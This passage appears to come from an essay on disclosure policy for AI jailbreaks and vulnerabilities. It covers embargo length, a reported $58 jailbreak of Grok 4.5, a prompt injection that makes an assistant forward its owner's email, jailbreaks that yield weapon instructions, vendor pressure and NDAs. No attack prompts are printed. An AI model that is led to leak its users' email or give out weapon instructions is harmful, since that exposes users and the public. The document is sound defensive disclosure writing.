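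Open-source developers are having a similar argument about software flaws found with language models. Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, was tempted to give up embargoes for these flaws because he assumed others could find them just as easily. Dahlman answered that this depends on whether finding the flaw took a small model on a home computer or tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. He added that dropping the embargo would not produce fixes any faster. Likewise, keeping a jailbreak secret gains little time if others can find it for $58, as FAR.AI could on Grok 4.5, and more if finding it took a specialist months.

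Users' right to know matters most when they can protect themselves. If an attack makes an assistant forward its owner's confidential email, the team can warn users to disconnect their mailboxes without describing the attack, even during the embargo. If a jailbreak produces weapon instructions, the public can do almost nothing with a warning, and an attacker may learn from it where to look. In that case the team should tell governments and affected providers early, and the public later.

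Publication can also put pressure on a company that has ignored a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, which they attribute to legal threats and broken promises by vendors. This pressure can work even if the team doesn't publish a working exploit. If SpaceXAI's customers learn that the company didn't answer a report about chemical weapons, they can demand an explanation without seeing the prompt. When the embargo ends, the team should therefore disclose that the provider didn't respond, but withhold the details that would help an attacker.

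A researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement without an end date may not be free to do even that. Before the first submission, while the company doesn't yet have the jailbreak, the researcher should ask for a date after which they may publish a general description, and for permission to tell other affected providers and the authorities at any time. If the company refuses, the researcher can decline the bounty and send the report through a channel that doesn't require such an agreement, like CERT/CC.
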